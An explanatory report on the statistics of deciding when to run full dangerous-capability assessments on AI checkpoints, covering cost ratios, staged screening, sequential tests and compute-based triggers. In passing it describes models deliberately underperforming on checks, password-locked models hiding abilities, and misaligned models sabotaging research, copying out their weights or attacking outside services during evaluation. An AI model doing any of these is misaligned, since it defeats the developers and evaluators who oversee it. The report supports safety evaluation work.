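A low early score always leaves some chance that full elicitation would put the model above the threshold. Whether a developer should accept that chance depends on how much the full assessment costs and how bad it would be to miss the capability. In the simplest case, the developer runs one check and then decides once whether to run the full assessment now or skip it.

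### The cost-ratio rule

Let p be the probability that the model is above the threshold, given its score. F is the cost of the full assessment. M is the loss from a miss, meaning how much worse things turn out than if the assessment had found the capability. Skipping the assessment costs p × M on average, and running it costs F whatever the result. If the full assessment never makes mistakes, the developer should run it when

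p × M > F, which means p > F ÷ M

For example, if an assessment costs $2 million and a miss costs $400 million, the ratio is 0.5%. The developer should then assess any model with more than a 1 in 200 chance of being above the threshold.

Doctors use similar reasoning when they decide whether to order a test. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* credits the idea to a 1980 model by Pauker and colleagues. The doctor orders a test when the probability of disease falls between two thresholds. Below the lower threshold the doctor neither tests nor treats, and above the upper one the doctor treats without testing.

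For AI developers, the equivalent of treatment is stronger safeguards. Suppose these cost B. Applying them without an assessment saves F, but wastes B if the model is actually below the threshold. It makes sense when

(1 − p) × B < F, which means p > 1 − F ÷ B

If the safeguards cost $10 million and the assessment costs $2 million, the developer should go straight to safeguards once p passes 80%. METR allows for this in its 2024 example protocol for testing autonomous capabilities. When results are too imprecise to place a model below the threshold, the developer can repeat the tests or treat the model as above the threshold.

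If safeguards cost less than an assessment, the only choice is between applying them and doing nothing. *The threshold model revisited* gives the general formula for when to treat a patient without a test, which here favors safeguards when p > B ÷ (B + M).

### A thousand checkpoints

Suppose a developer checks 1,000 checkpoints, of which 50 are above the threshold. The check has 80% sensitivity, so it flags 40 of the 50, and 90% specificity, so it clears 855 of the other 950.

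| | Above the threshold | Below the threshold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Cleared | 10 | 855 | 865 |

Of the 865 cleared checkpoints, 10 (1.2%) are misses. Skipping the full assessment on all of them saves 865 assessments but leaves the 10 misses undetected, so it is worthwhile only if catching one miss is worth less than 86.5 assessments.

Among the flagged checkpoints, 30% are above the threshold, so assessing them is worthwhile if a miss costs more than about 3.4 assessments. The check is therefore useful only if a miss costs between 3.4 and 86.5 times as much as an assessment. Below that range, no checkpoint is worth assessing. Above it, the developer should assess all 1,000, even though the check classifies 89.5% of them correctly.

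The break-even point depends on the base rate (the share of checkpoints above the threshold) and the check's sensitivity. Specificity is 90% throughout this table.

| Base rate | Sensitivity | Misses among cleared checkpoints | Break-even cost of a miss, in assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 0.2% | 447 |
| 5% | 80% | 1.2% | 87 |
| 20% | 80% | 5.3% | 19 |
| 50% | 80% | 18.2% | 5.5 |
| 5% | 60% | 2.3% | 44 |
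| 5% | 90% | 0.6% | 172 |
| 5% | 99% | 0.06% | 1,711 |

The general formula uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

odds that a cleared model is above = odds before the check × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity

Halving the initial odds therefore helps as much as halving the share of dangerous models that the check misses. In practice the initial odds probably matter more, because they vary more. A small research model might have a 1% chance of being above the threshold and a new flagship model a 50% chance, which makes the flagship's odds 99 times as high. Raising sensitivity from 60% to 90% reduces misses only by a factor of four. A check that was good enough for last year's small models can therefore be far too weak for a flagship, even if it is equally accurate on both.

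A sensitivity of 99% would make a big difference, but developers can't currently show that their checks reach it. To be 95% confident that a check does, a developer would need to test it on about 300 models above the threshold without a miss, but Astra was OpenAI's first model at its Critical level for cybersecurity.

Specificity has little effect on the break-even point. Lowering specificity to 70% moves it only from 86.5 to 67.5 assessments, but adds 190 false alarms.

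### The score at which to draw the line

The 1.2% is an average over all the cleared checkpoints. A checkpoint just below the cut-off is more likely to be dangerous than one that scored close to zero, so the average is a poor guide to where the cut-off should be. Suppose the cut-off in the example was 10, and the scores were distributed like this:

| Early score | Above the threshold | Below the threshold | Chance of being above | Assessments per capability found |
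|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 40 | 95 | 29.6% | 3.4 |
| 6 to 9 | 6 | 75 | 7.4% | 13.5 |
| 3 to 5 | 3 | 180 | 1.6% | 61 |
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 600 | 0.2% | 601 |

If preventing a miss is worth 50 assessments, the cut-off should be lowered to 6. Assessing the 81 checkpoints that scored 6 to 9 would prevent six misses, which is worth 300 assessments. Assessing the next 183 would prevent only three, worth 150, so the cut-off shouldn't be any lower. The average of 86.5 assessments per prevented miss is misleading here, because it suggests leaving the cut-off unchanged. If preventing a miss is worth 100 assessments, the cut-off should be 3, and if it is worth more than 601, the developer should assess every checkpoint.

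So the best cut-off is the score at which the chance of being above the threshold equals F ÷ M. This chance is hardest to estimate at the bottom of the range, where the figures depend on very few cases. One additional dangerous checkpoint among those that scored 0 to 2 would halve the last figure in the table, to about 300.

### Errors in the full assessment

So far the full assessment has been perfect, but real ones give only a lower bound, as Barnett and Thiergart point out. If the full assessment finds only a share s of the capabilities that the check missed, the rule becomes

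p > F ÷ (s × M)

With s at 80%, the break-even cost of a miss rises from 86.5 assessments to 108. Skipping a worse assessment looks more attractive because there is less to gain from running it. The value of s may also be lower for cleared models than for flagged ones, because a model that deliberately underperforms on a quick check may do the same on a long one.

False alarms in the full assessment also add to its cost. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* includes them in its equations because they lead doctors to treat some healthy patients. If an AI assessment wrongly placed 5% of safe models above the threshold, and each error led to $10 million of unnecessary safeguards, false alarms would add nearly $500,000 to the average cost of assessing a model that is probably safe.

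Not every miss is equally costly, either. In the mathematical model in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, tests detect each level of danger at some rate r. If r is constant, the chance of missing a model that is a distance d above the threshold is

P(miss) = e^(−r × d)

If r is 2, the tests miss 37% of models half a unit above the threshold, but only 2% of models two units above it. Most misses would then be models barely above the threshold, which would probably do less harm than the average dangerous model, so M should be lower. But this assumes that more dangerous models are always easier to catch. Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models, which hid strong abilities, were an exception.

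### What a full assessment costs

METR designed its example protocol so that a small team could complete it in about a month for a few million dollars. The same document also gives a tighter target of under $2 million and under a month. Ten assessments a year at $2 million each would cost $20 million, and METR thinks spending much more than that could become a significant expense for the smallest leading developers. These figures are targets from 2024, not records of actual spending. They cover only autonomous capabilities, so a developer would have to pay separately to assess biological risks.

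Newer figures are mostly for staff and time. OpenAI took about four weeks to confirm Astra's cybersecurity rating. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months. This is only a rough guide to the staff time a deep capability assessment needs, because they will study an alignment question, whether models try to subvert their developer's control.

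Tests vary widely in the time and resources they need. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers can compare a new model with earlier ones on automated benchmarks within days. In other tests, novices simulate a large part of an attack, some with the model's help and some without. The Forum calls these simulations extremely resource intensive and says they may not be feasible for every model.

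Test materials can also be expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal of the evaluation company EquiStamp describes a request for a harder cybersecurity benchmark based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal says he would have to buy information about these flaws on the exploit market, where each can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, up to METR's entire target for an assessment, though evaluators could reuse them for other models.

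If each assessment costs $2 million, the break-even cost of a miss in the thousand-checkpoint example is $173 million. It is hard to tell whether a real miss would cost more than that. If a miss had a 1% chance of leading to a $100 billion disaster, the average loss would be $1 billion, the price of 500 assessments. That would justify assessing every checkpoint that scored 3 or more. But the probability and the cost of a disaster are both guesses, and if the probability were 0.1%, the cut-off would rise to 6.

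A developer can set a limit on risk instead of estimating how much harm a catastrophe would do. In METR's example, each developer might accept less than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe over its lifetime, which could mean less than 0.1% for the next few increases in scale. METR notes that this is much laxer than most industries would tolerate. If 1.2% of cleared models are misses, a cleared model meets the 0.1% limit only if fewer than about 9% of misses lead to catastrophe.

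The developer pays for the assessment, but other people would bear much of the loss from a missed capability. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore set the cut-off too high.

### What false alarms cost

In the thousand-checkpoint example, 95 of the 135 alarms are false. Each false alarm means paying for an assessment and may also cause a delay. METR considers a month a reasonable time to pause a release or an increase in scale, but a developer in close competition may disagree.

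The delay depends on when the alarm comes. *We need 3rd party training run assessments*, a 2026 post from Apollo Research, points out that testing a final or nearly final model holds up its release. It argues that evaluators can avoid this delay by studying intermediate checkpoints while training continues. The post is mainly about detecting models that secretly pursue their own goals, but the same reasoning applies to capability tests. An early false alarm should therefore cause less delay than a late one, provided that it's safe to continue training while the alarm is investigated.

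False alarms also take up experts' time. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model. If a team has enough specialists to assess 45 models properly and the check flags 135, each model gets a third of the effort it needs. The team can then miss a real capability in one model because it spent time on false alarms in others.

Evaluators may also stop taking the alarms seriously. With a base rate of 5%, 70% of the alarms in the example are false, and with a base rate of 1%, 93% are. If evaluators therefore assessed only three quarters of the flagged checkpoints properly, they would find about 30 of the 50 dangerous ones instead of 40. Lowering the cut-off can thus reduce the number of dangerous checkpoints found unless the developer also hires more evaluators.

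A false alarm still has some value because it adds to the developer's paired data. According to the Frontier Model Forum, earlier assessments can also help developers plan safeguards and may reduce the total amount of testing.

### What a miss costs before release

A missed capability can do harm even if the developer never releases the model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, describes three ways this could happen. Outsiders could steal the weights, employees could misuse the model, or the model could pursue goals nobody intended. In the last case, the model might sabotage research, copy its own weights out of the company or persuade people to help it.

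If a developer bases its security on test results and the tests underestimate a model, it will protect the model's weights less than it should. Employees may also give the model access to code, computers and confidential data that they would have withheld if they had known how capable it was.

METR lists four decisions that can depend on a capability score: whether to keep the weights, use the model internally, release it, or build an improved version, for instance with four times the effective compute. A wrong score can therefore lead to several bad decisions, and further training can make the mistake worse because the improved version will probably be more dangerous than the model the check missed.

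METR concludes that developers should at least test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation attacked Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, goes further in a post quoted by Axios, saying that a smart misaligned model will already do harm during training or internal evaluations.

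If Hobbhahn is right, a full assessment can be dangerous, because evaluators give the model tools and often remove its refusals. F should then include the cost of secure containment and the risk that it fails. This danger is a reason to improve containment first, but a weak reason to skip the assessment, since an untested model in ordinary internal use may have just as much access and less supervision.

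*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, recommends that independent evaluators work continuously inside developers and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. Such a team would cost more than a single assessment, but it could probably assess each additional checkpoint for less because it would already know the developer's systems.

### Misses that later safeguards can correct

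An early miss may do little harm if the developer catches it in time. The Frontier Model Forum says that misuse by people with few resources usually becomes a significant concern only once a model is widely available, so developers can address it closer to release. METR accepts that a developer can end some risks by withdrawing public access or stopping internal use.

The rule can account for the chance that a later assessment will catch a miss. Suppose the loss from an uncorrected miss equals the cost of 500 assessments, but a full assessment before release would catch 90% of misses before they did any harm. The average loss from an early miss is then the cost of 50 assessments, plus the loss from finding out late. In the example with four score ranges, the cut-off rises from 3 to 6.

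Withdrawing a model doesn't work for every danger. METR points out that stopping all use of a model doesn't remove the risk of theft, because the weights still exist. The developer can't get them back once someone has stolen them. The Forum says that autonomous capabilities, deceptive capabilities and those especially useful to sophisticated attackers could all pose risks before release. It also warns that being able to withdraw a model quickly helps mainly with harms that grow gradually, and much less with sudden, severe ones.

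A separate cut-off for each kind of danger therefore makes sense. A developer might use 6 for help to amateur criminals, but 3 for hacking skills that would make the weights worth stealing. The higher cut-off is justified only if the developer does a thorough assessment before release regardless of the early score. If the developer also skips that assessment when the early score is low, an early miss again costs as much as 500 assessments.

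## Testing repeatedly and in stages

The cost-ratio rule covers a single decision made after a single check. In practice, a developer can test many checkpoints during one training run, and can add tests that take more resources than the quick check but fewer than the full assessment.

### From a cheap screen to the full assessment

In a staged design, every checkpoint takes a cheap test, and only those that reach its cut-off go on to a more expensive one. The safest cheap test is an easier version of the dangerous task that any model able to do the real task could also do. If the real task is to find and exploit a flaw in a program, evaluators could tell the model where the flaw is and ask only for the exploit. A model should pass this version before it can pass the real one, so the developer can postpone the real test while the model still fails the easier version. The easier version is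 also more informative early on, when scores on the real task would all be close to zero.

This design meets Barnett and Thiergart's condition that success on the easier task must be necessary for success on the dangerous one, but only if evaluators put the same elicitation effort into both. If evaluators use a plain prompt on the easier task and a good scaffold on the dangerous one, a model could fail the first and pass the second. They also need to have the full test ready before the model passes the easier one, or the developer will have to pause training while they build it.

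If no easier version exists, evaluators can use a different cheap test and set a low cut-off. The less predictable the relationship between the two tests, the lower the cut-off has to be.

Each extra stage of testing saves money but lets more dangerous checkpoints go undetected. Suppose a screen catches 90% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flags 30% of safe ones. Of the checkpoints flagged, a middle test then catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 20% of the safe ones.

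| | Above the threshold | Below the threshold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All checkpoints | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Flagged by the screen | 90 | 270 | 360 |
| Flagged again by the middle test | 81 | 54 | 135 |

If a full assessment costs $2 million and the middle test costs $50,000, adding the middle test saves $432 million overall but misses nine additional dangerous checkpoints. Adding it is therefore worthwhile only if preventing each miss is worth less than $48 million, the cost of 24 full assessments.

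A middle stage can also show whether it is safe to run the full assessment. Evaluators can start with few tools and little access, then add more if the results suggest it is safe. This is a sensible precaution if, as Marius Hobbhahn warns, a misaligned model could do harm during internal evaluations.

*Small Experiments, Cheaper Decisions* (2026) tested staged selection of language model training recipes, using small pretraining runs in stages of 10 minutes, 60 minutes and 12 hours. The favored recipe still came first in all four comparisons at 12 hours. But only three recipes ran for that long, so the result doesn't show how any recipes eliminated earlier would have performed.

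### Stopping a test once the evidence is clear

A check doesn't need a fixed number of attempts. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945 and long used in industrial inspection, updates the evidence after every attempt and stops when it is strong enough. The evaluator chooses a pass rate that would be harmless and a higher one that would call for a full assessment, then calculates a likelihood ratio:

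ratio = P(results so far | higher pass rate) ÷ P(results so far | harmless pass rate)

The false-alarm rate α and the miss rate β that the evaluator will accept determine two bounds:

- Flag the model if the ratio reaches (1 − β) ÷ α.
- Clear the model if the ratio falls to β ÷ (1 − α).

If the harmless pass rate is 10%, the higher one is 30%, α is 5% and β is 1%, the bounds are 19.8 and 0.0105. Each success triples the ratio (0.3 ÷ 0.1), and each failure multiplies it by 0.78 (0.7 ÷ 0.9). Three straight successes raise the ratio to 27, above the upper bound, so the evaluator flags the model. Clearing the model takes 19 straight failures, because even a model with a 30% pass rate fails most of the time. A single early success raises the required number of failures to 23.

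A fixed-length test with the same error rates needs 62 attempts. Wald's test needs roughly 40 on average if the true pass rate is 10%, and roughly 20 if it is 30%. It takes longest when the true rate is about 19%, where it averages more than 50 attempts and sometimes needs well over 62. *ConSol* (2025), which uses the test to decide when a language model has sampled enough lines of reasoning, explains that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer attempts on average. This holds if the attempts are independent and the true pass rate is one of the two chosen for the test.

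The 1% miss rate accounts only for chance. If a model passes 10% of the time with a plain prompt but would pass 30% of the time with a better scaffold, the test will usually clear it. Evaluators also need to spread the attempts over many tasks, since 19 failures at one hard task are weak evidence about the others.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applied Wald's test to check whether a change had made a language-model agent worse. The test reduced the number of trials by 78% across three scenarios. Bhardwaj also allows an "inconclusive" verdict when there are too few trials to decide.

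Evaluators can also stop testing once the estimated score is precise enough, whatever the score is. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes an AISI tool that does this. In nine trial settings, it removed 57% to 97% of the planned attempts and changed the average score by only 0.6 percentage points. When a model's estimated success rate is below 1%, the tool treats the estimate as five times less precise than it is, which keeps the test going long enough to observe rare successes. None of the nine settings had a success rate low enough to trigger this safeguard, although Pilditch tested it separately. The method assumes that the order of the results doesn't matter, so evaluators shouldn't pool attempts from successive checkpoints of an improving model.

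Stopping early could shorten some agent tests much more than others. In *ParEvalLayer*, Huang and Shen (2026) replayed completed comparisons between pairs of agents as if each had stopped early. On three benchmarks, 15% to 25% of the tasks were enough to reach the same conclusions as the full data. SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs, required 90%, and on SWE-bench Lite, another such set, too many comparisons were still unresolved at 95%. Huang and Shen warn that running the cheapest tasks first can cover only a narrow part of a benchmark. Their rule may also give no verdict if the evidence is too weak. In a safety check, that result should lead to a full assessment, because it is not evidence that the model is below the threshold.

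### False alarms from repeated looks

Suppose a developer tests ten harmless checkpoints, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If the developer instead looks ten times at one growing set of results, the chance is about 19%, because consecutive looks share most of their data.

Group sequential methods, which medical researchers developed for clinical trials, keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5% by using a stricter threshold at each look at the data. Pocock's version uses the same threshold every time. With five looks, a result must have a p-value below about 1.6% to raise an alarm. O'Brien and Fleming's version is extremely strict at first and close to the usual 5% at the last look. Pocock's version suits capability checks better because early alarms are the most useful.

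*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied Pocock's method to existing results from 206 models that process both images and text. In the trial most like a capability check, the researchers dropped any model that scored below 60 points and measured the rest to within two points. They used 30% of the test examples and dropped 86 models early. Comparisons between models less than 1.2 points apart typically required the whole benchmark. A developer can likewise expect to save the most testing on models that score far from the cut-off.

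Pocock's method requires the evaluator to fix the number of looks in advance, which is awkward if training might run longer than planned. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) avoids this with a measure of evidence that starts at 1 and, if nothing is wrong, has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the auditor looks. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) offers a similar guarantee for testing whether two versions of a model behave differently, which could be useful for comparing checkpoints.

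All of these methods reduce false alarms by requiring more evidence, so they also make some true alarms later or less likely. For example, retesting every flagged checkpoint and requiring a second, independent alarm cuts the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.25%, but a check that catches 80% of dangerous models then catches only 64%. When missing a dangerous model would be much worse than running an unnecessary assessment, it may be better to keep the 5% limit and accept the false alarms.

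### Cumulative sums for a changing model

Wald's test and group sequential limits assume that the model stays the same while the evidence builds up. The cumulative-sum chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial quality control, is designed to detect a change at an unknown time. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses it to detect when a model becomes confident during a single answer, gives the rule:

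Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + Zᵢ), starting from S₀ = 0

Here Z is the evidence of a change in the latest result, and the alarm sounds when S reaches a set level h. For checks during training, Z could be the score minus the developer's forecast, minus an allowance for ordinary variation. In this invented example, the allowance is 1 point and h is 5.

| Check | Points above forecast | After allowance | Running sum |
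|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 6.0 (alarm) |

No score is more than 3 points above the forecast, so a rule that required a 4-point gap would not raise an alarm. The sum can't fall below zero, which prevents low scores early in training from canceling out a later rise. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) recommends the method for subtle, gradual changes and describes its use in monitoring AI that analyzes audio recordings for signs of COVID-19. The method is less useful for detecting a sudden jump, which would be obvious from a single score.

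*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes this kind of monitoring for deployed models, but it worked poorly in one trial on conversations. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed a cumulative-sum rule on GPT-4o-mini and applied it unchanged to two other models, where it detected 6 of 18 planned drifts in one and 1 of 18 in the other. In some of the study's other conversations, performance began to fall at the first turn, so there was no normal period for comparison. Training has the same problem, since a constantly improving model has no stable level. The chart therefore depends on an accurate forecast, and a forecast that is too high will hide real gains. Nobody appears to have published a test of cumulative sums on dangerous-capability scores during training.

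### Misses that several checks share

Repeated checks can also make a developer overconfident that a model is safe. Suppose three checks each miss 20% of dangerous models. If their errors are independent, all three will miss a dangerous model only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). But if every miss has the same cause, such as a prompt that fails to elicit the capability, the three together still miss 20%.

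Even partial overlap removes much of the benefit. Suppose half of each check's misses, or 10% of dangerous models, have a cause shared by all three checks, and the other misses are independent. The three checks together then miss about 10% of dangerous models, more than twelve times the rate if all misses were independent.

Repeating the same check with a new random seed reduces only the misses caused by chance. Reducing other misses requires checks that elicit the capability in different ways. One check might measure the probability the model assigns to an expert's solution, another might test a copy of the checkpoint fine-tuned on a few good examples, and a third might run a short agent task in a different scaffold. In some of the password-locked models described earlier, fine-tuning recovered the hidden ability where prompting and steering had failed. A developer could estimate how often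 its checks fail together by hiding the same ability in several such models, each in a different way, and running every check on each model.

Overlap has the opposite effect in a staged design, where a checkpoint gets a full assessment only if every stage flags it. Two stages that each catch 90% of dangerous models catch 81% together if their errors are independent, but 90% if they miss the same models. Varied checks therefore help when any one alarm is enough, but can cause a staged design to miss more dangerous models.

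### A model of late detection

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* models what happens when developers test increasingly dangerous AI systems over time. It has four main variables:

- **y_t** is the actual level of danger at time t, on a single scale.
- **y\*** is the danger threshold.
- **r(y)** is the sensitivity of the tests at each level of danger.
- **ŷ** is the highest level of danger that the tests have detected.

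The tests can't detect danger that isn't there, so ŷ is never above y_t. The formula given earlier for the chance of a miss assumed constant sensitivity. If sensitivity varies, the chance depends on the total between the threshold and the system's actual level:

P(miss) = e^(−∫ r(y) dy), integrated from y\* to y_t

The paper measures two kinds of failure, bias and lag. Bias is the average gap between ŷ and y_t. If sensitivity is constant, the estimate settles at about 1/r below the true value, so doubling the sensitivity halves the bias. Lag is the time between the crossing and its detection.

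In the paper's main example, danger runs from 0 to 10 and rises by one level per time step, and the threshold is 5. The table compares a strong set of tests (r = 2) with a weak one (r = 0.5). In the table's second case, evaluators have built few tests for danger above level 6, and the sensitivity of both sets falls to 0.1 above that level.

| | Strong tests | Weak tests |
|---|---|---|
| Same sensitivity at every level: crossing never detected | Almost never | Just under 10% |
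| Same sensitivity at every level: average lag if detected | 0.5 steps | 1.5 steps |
| Few tests above level 6: crossing never detected | About 10% | About 40% |
| Few tests above level 6: average lag if detected | Just under 0.5 steps | 1.27 steps |

The weak tests' average lag is shorter in the second case only because the average excludes the many crossings they never detect. A developer that tracked only this lag could wrongly conclude that its testing had improved.

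Bias also grows quickly above level 6, because the estimate stays near the highest level the tests cover well while the actual danger keeps rising. To the developer, this would look like a plateau in capabilities. If the threshold is in the poorly tested range, the chance of missing the crossing can exceed 80%.

The paper recommends dividing the budget between tests near the current estimate and tests for more severe danger. If evaluators spend everything near the current estimate, they base each new set of tests on an estimate that is already too low, and the bias builds up. Testing only at the threshold prevents them from seeing the trend towards it, so they may have no safeguards ready when a model reaches it. Starting late makes testing more expensive, because evaluators must build more tests in less time while knowing less about the trend.

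Under the model's assumption that a test gives the same result each time, rerunning an old suite on a more capable system provides information only about levels of danger that the system has newly reached. New tests also help at levels already covered. If their results are independent of the old ones, as the model assumes, a second suite as good as the first would cut a 40% chance of a miss to 16%. If both suites had the same elicitation gap, the chance could stay at 40%.

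These figures are illustrations, since nobody has measured r for real tests. The paper discusses evaluations by Apollo Research and METR but does not convert their results into sensitivities, which it describes as too difficult. It also leaves out false alarms and treats danger as a single quantity, although a model might be good at hacking and poor at biology. The recommendation to test on both sides of the threshold seems sound even without exact values, because a gap in coverage delays detection.

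### Questions chosen to suit the checkpoint

A fixed set of questions is inefficient for tracking a model through training. Most are too hard for early checkpoints and too easy for late ones. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, adapted a method from educational testing that selects each question according to the answers so far. It begins with an equation for the chance that a model of ability θ answers a question correctly:

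p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. The researchers estimated both from the results of 102 earlier models. After each answer, their software updates the estimate of θ and selects the remaining question with the most information:

information = a² × p × (1 − p)

A question gives the most information when the model has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. When a equals 1, a question that matches the model's ability provides 0.25 units of information, and one three units harder provides 0.045, less than a fifth as much.

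Tests of the method covered six models, with 61 to 94 checkpoints each, and six benchmarks. On MMLU, the method used a fiftieth as many questions as random selection, yet its scores were less erratic and better predicted the models' ranks on a related benchmark. Its advantage was greatest on very short tests. Compared with random selection, it reduced the error in predicted rank, averaged over all the benchmarks, from 20.0 to 10.1 with ten questions, but only from 9.1 to 8.3 with 500.

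Evaluators can also stop testing once the ability estimate is precise enough. On HellaSwag, one model needed about 20 questions at the start of training and more than 80 midway through. In 100-question tests on MMLU, the adaptive method also selected fewer mislabeled questions, averaging 0.01 per test compared with 0.75 for random selection.

Unlike Wald's test and cumulative sums, this method has been tried directly on unfinished language models. But the trial used ordinary benchmarks, and the method is weakest on questions that no earlier model could answer. These questions matter most for a safety check, because a newly dangerous model would spend much of its test on them. The method gives them all the same maximum difficulty, so it can't determine which ones a stronger new model should get first or how much a correct answer should count.

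Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness more widely in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on shortening benchmarks. When a new model is much stronger than earlier ones, methods that rely on the earlier models' answers may do only about as well as random selection. *Position* (2025), a paper on what AI evaluations measure, adds that two models with equal accuracy can get different ability estimates if they miss different questions. A cut-off set in percentage points therefore doesn't convert neatly into one on the ability scale. For dangerous capabilities, evaluators could choose most questions adaptively but always include some of the hardest ones.

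### When to run the next check

Running checks on fixed dates is easy to organize, especially for outside evaluators, but the amount of training between checks can vary greatly. A month might include most of a pretraining run or almost no training.

Spacing checks by compute fixes this. Each doubling of compute tends to matter more than each additional unit, so it makes sense to check each time the total has grown by a set factor. Checking at every doubling takes seven checks to cover the last 99% of a run. But in small models, the copying skill typically appeared at 1.19 times the training step of its internal precursor, so a check at every doubling would fall between the two only about a quarter of the time. To guarantee a check between them, the total could grow by less than 19% from one check to the next, which would take about 27 checks over the last 99% of the run. That many checks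 would be feasible if each took minutes, but not if each took days.

A developer can run fewer checks by concentrating them where new capabilities are most likely to appear. Hillebrandt (2023), in *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*, argues that the intervals between tests should shrink exponentially as a run approaches the level of the best existing model. Before that point, developers know roughly what to expect from their experience with older models. For a new algorithm or dataset, Hillebrandt recommends first training and testing a small model, using much less compute than the leading models did. If the small model is unusually good, a large one could be far ahead of the trend.

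Compute is a poor guide to how far apart checks should be once the kind of training changes. In the experiment on nine checkpoints, the largest gain in agent skill came when the developers first added recorded agent runs to the training data. Reinforcement learning can also change a model's abilities greatly with far less compute than pretraining. Checking at the start and end of each stage, and several more times soon after any change in the data or method, would cover these periods better than spacing checks by compute.

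A developer can space tests by measured progress, using the scores so far to decide when to test next. Suppose the cut-off is 30 points, the latest score is 18, and the fastest gain in any earlier run was 6 points per doubling of compute. The model could reach the cut-off in two doublings, so the developer might test again after one. Tests become more frequent as the model approaches the cut-off, but this schedule works only if scores rise before the capability arrives. A checkpoint that scores zero because it can't write a valid command would get the longest interval, even if a short stage of fine-tuning would give it a high score.

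A developer can protect against this by combining the schedules and running the next check at whichever point comes first. Measured progress could then bring a check forward, but could not delay it past the next change in training or past a maximum interval in compute, like the ones some safety policies set.

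## What sets off a full assessment under current policies

Company policies and laws already specify events that trigger an evaluation. These triggers are based on six main quantities, and each quantity could fail to flag a dangerous model in a different way.

| Trigger point | What it catches | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Very large training runs, before any test | Smaller models that are capable because of better data or methods |
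| Effective compute | Gains from better training methods as well as from more compute | Gains from reinforcement learning and tools, if evaluators measure it on the base model |
| Calendar time | Gradual improvement in elicitation, including for old models | Fast progress between two dates |
| Stage of development | Every model that reaches the stage, whatever its score | Harm at an earlier stage |
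| Test score | Skill in the dangerous field itself | Skill that the test fails to bring out |
| Training loss | Unusual progress in pretraining, at no extra cost | Gains made after pretraining |

Each rule also needs a margin for how much full elicitation would raise the score. In the published cases described earlier, the increase ranged from 8 to 66 percentage points.

### Training compute

The EU's AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. California's SB 53 (2025) uses 10²⁶ to define a frontier model. A common approximation shows how large these figures are:

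training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For the larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion parameters and was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, this gives about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a tenth of the EU figure.

Using compute as the trigger lets a developer know before training starts whether a full assessment will be needed, and a model can't lower its training compute by underperforming on tests. But the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which training methods become three times as efficient in a year. At that rate, a model trained with just under the legal limit would perform about as well as one trained two years earlier with nine times as much compute.

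Neither law's figure is based on an elicitation gap. The figures mainly determine which developers have duties under the law, so they are a poor guide to which checkpoint needs a full assessment.

### Anthropic's fourfold rule

Effective compute is meant to fix the problem of improving methods. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, used it in an unusually explicit rule for skipping a full assessment. Anthropic compared each model with the last one it had fully assessed, and ran a new full assessment if either of these conditions held:

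- The model's results on automated tests in risk-relevant fields had improved by as much as a fourfold increase in effective compute would improve them.
- Six months' worth of progress in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

If neither condition was met, the policy required no further testing, but the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could still order an assessment.

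Effective compute depends on how performance grows with ordinary training compute. Suppose scores on the automated tests have risen by 5 points with each doubling of compute. A new model that scores 10 points higher than the last assessed one has gained the equivalent of two doublings, or four times the effective compute. The figure is the same whether the developer used four times the compute, or twice the compute with methods twice as efficient. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining using a weighted mix of datasets, such as coding and science, but called the best way to do so an open research question.

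Comparing each model with the last one assessed prevents small gains from adding up unnoticed. If a developer compared each model only with its immediate predecessor, ten models in a row could each gain a factor of two without setting off an assessment. Under Anthropic's rule, the second model in that series would set one off.

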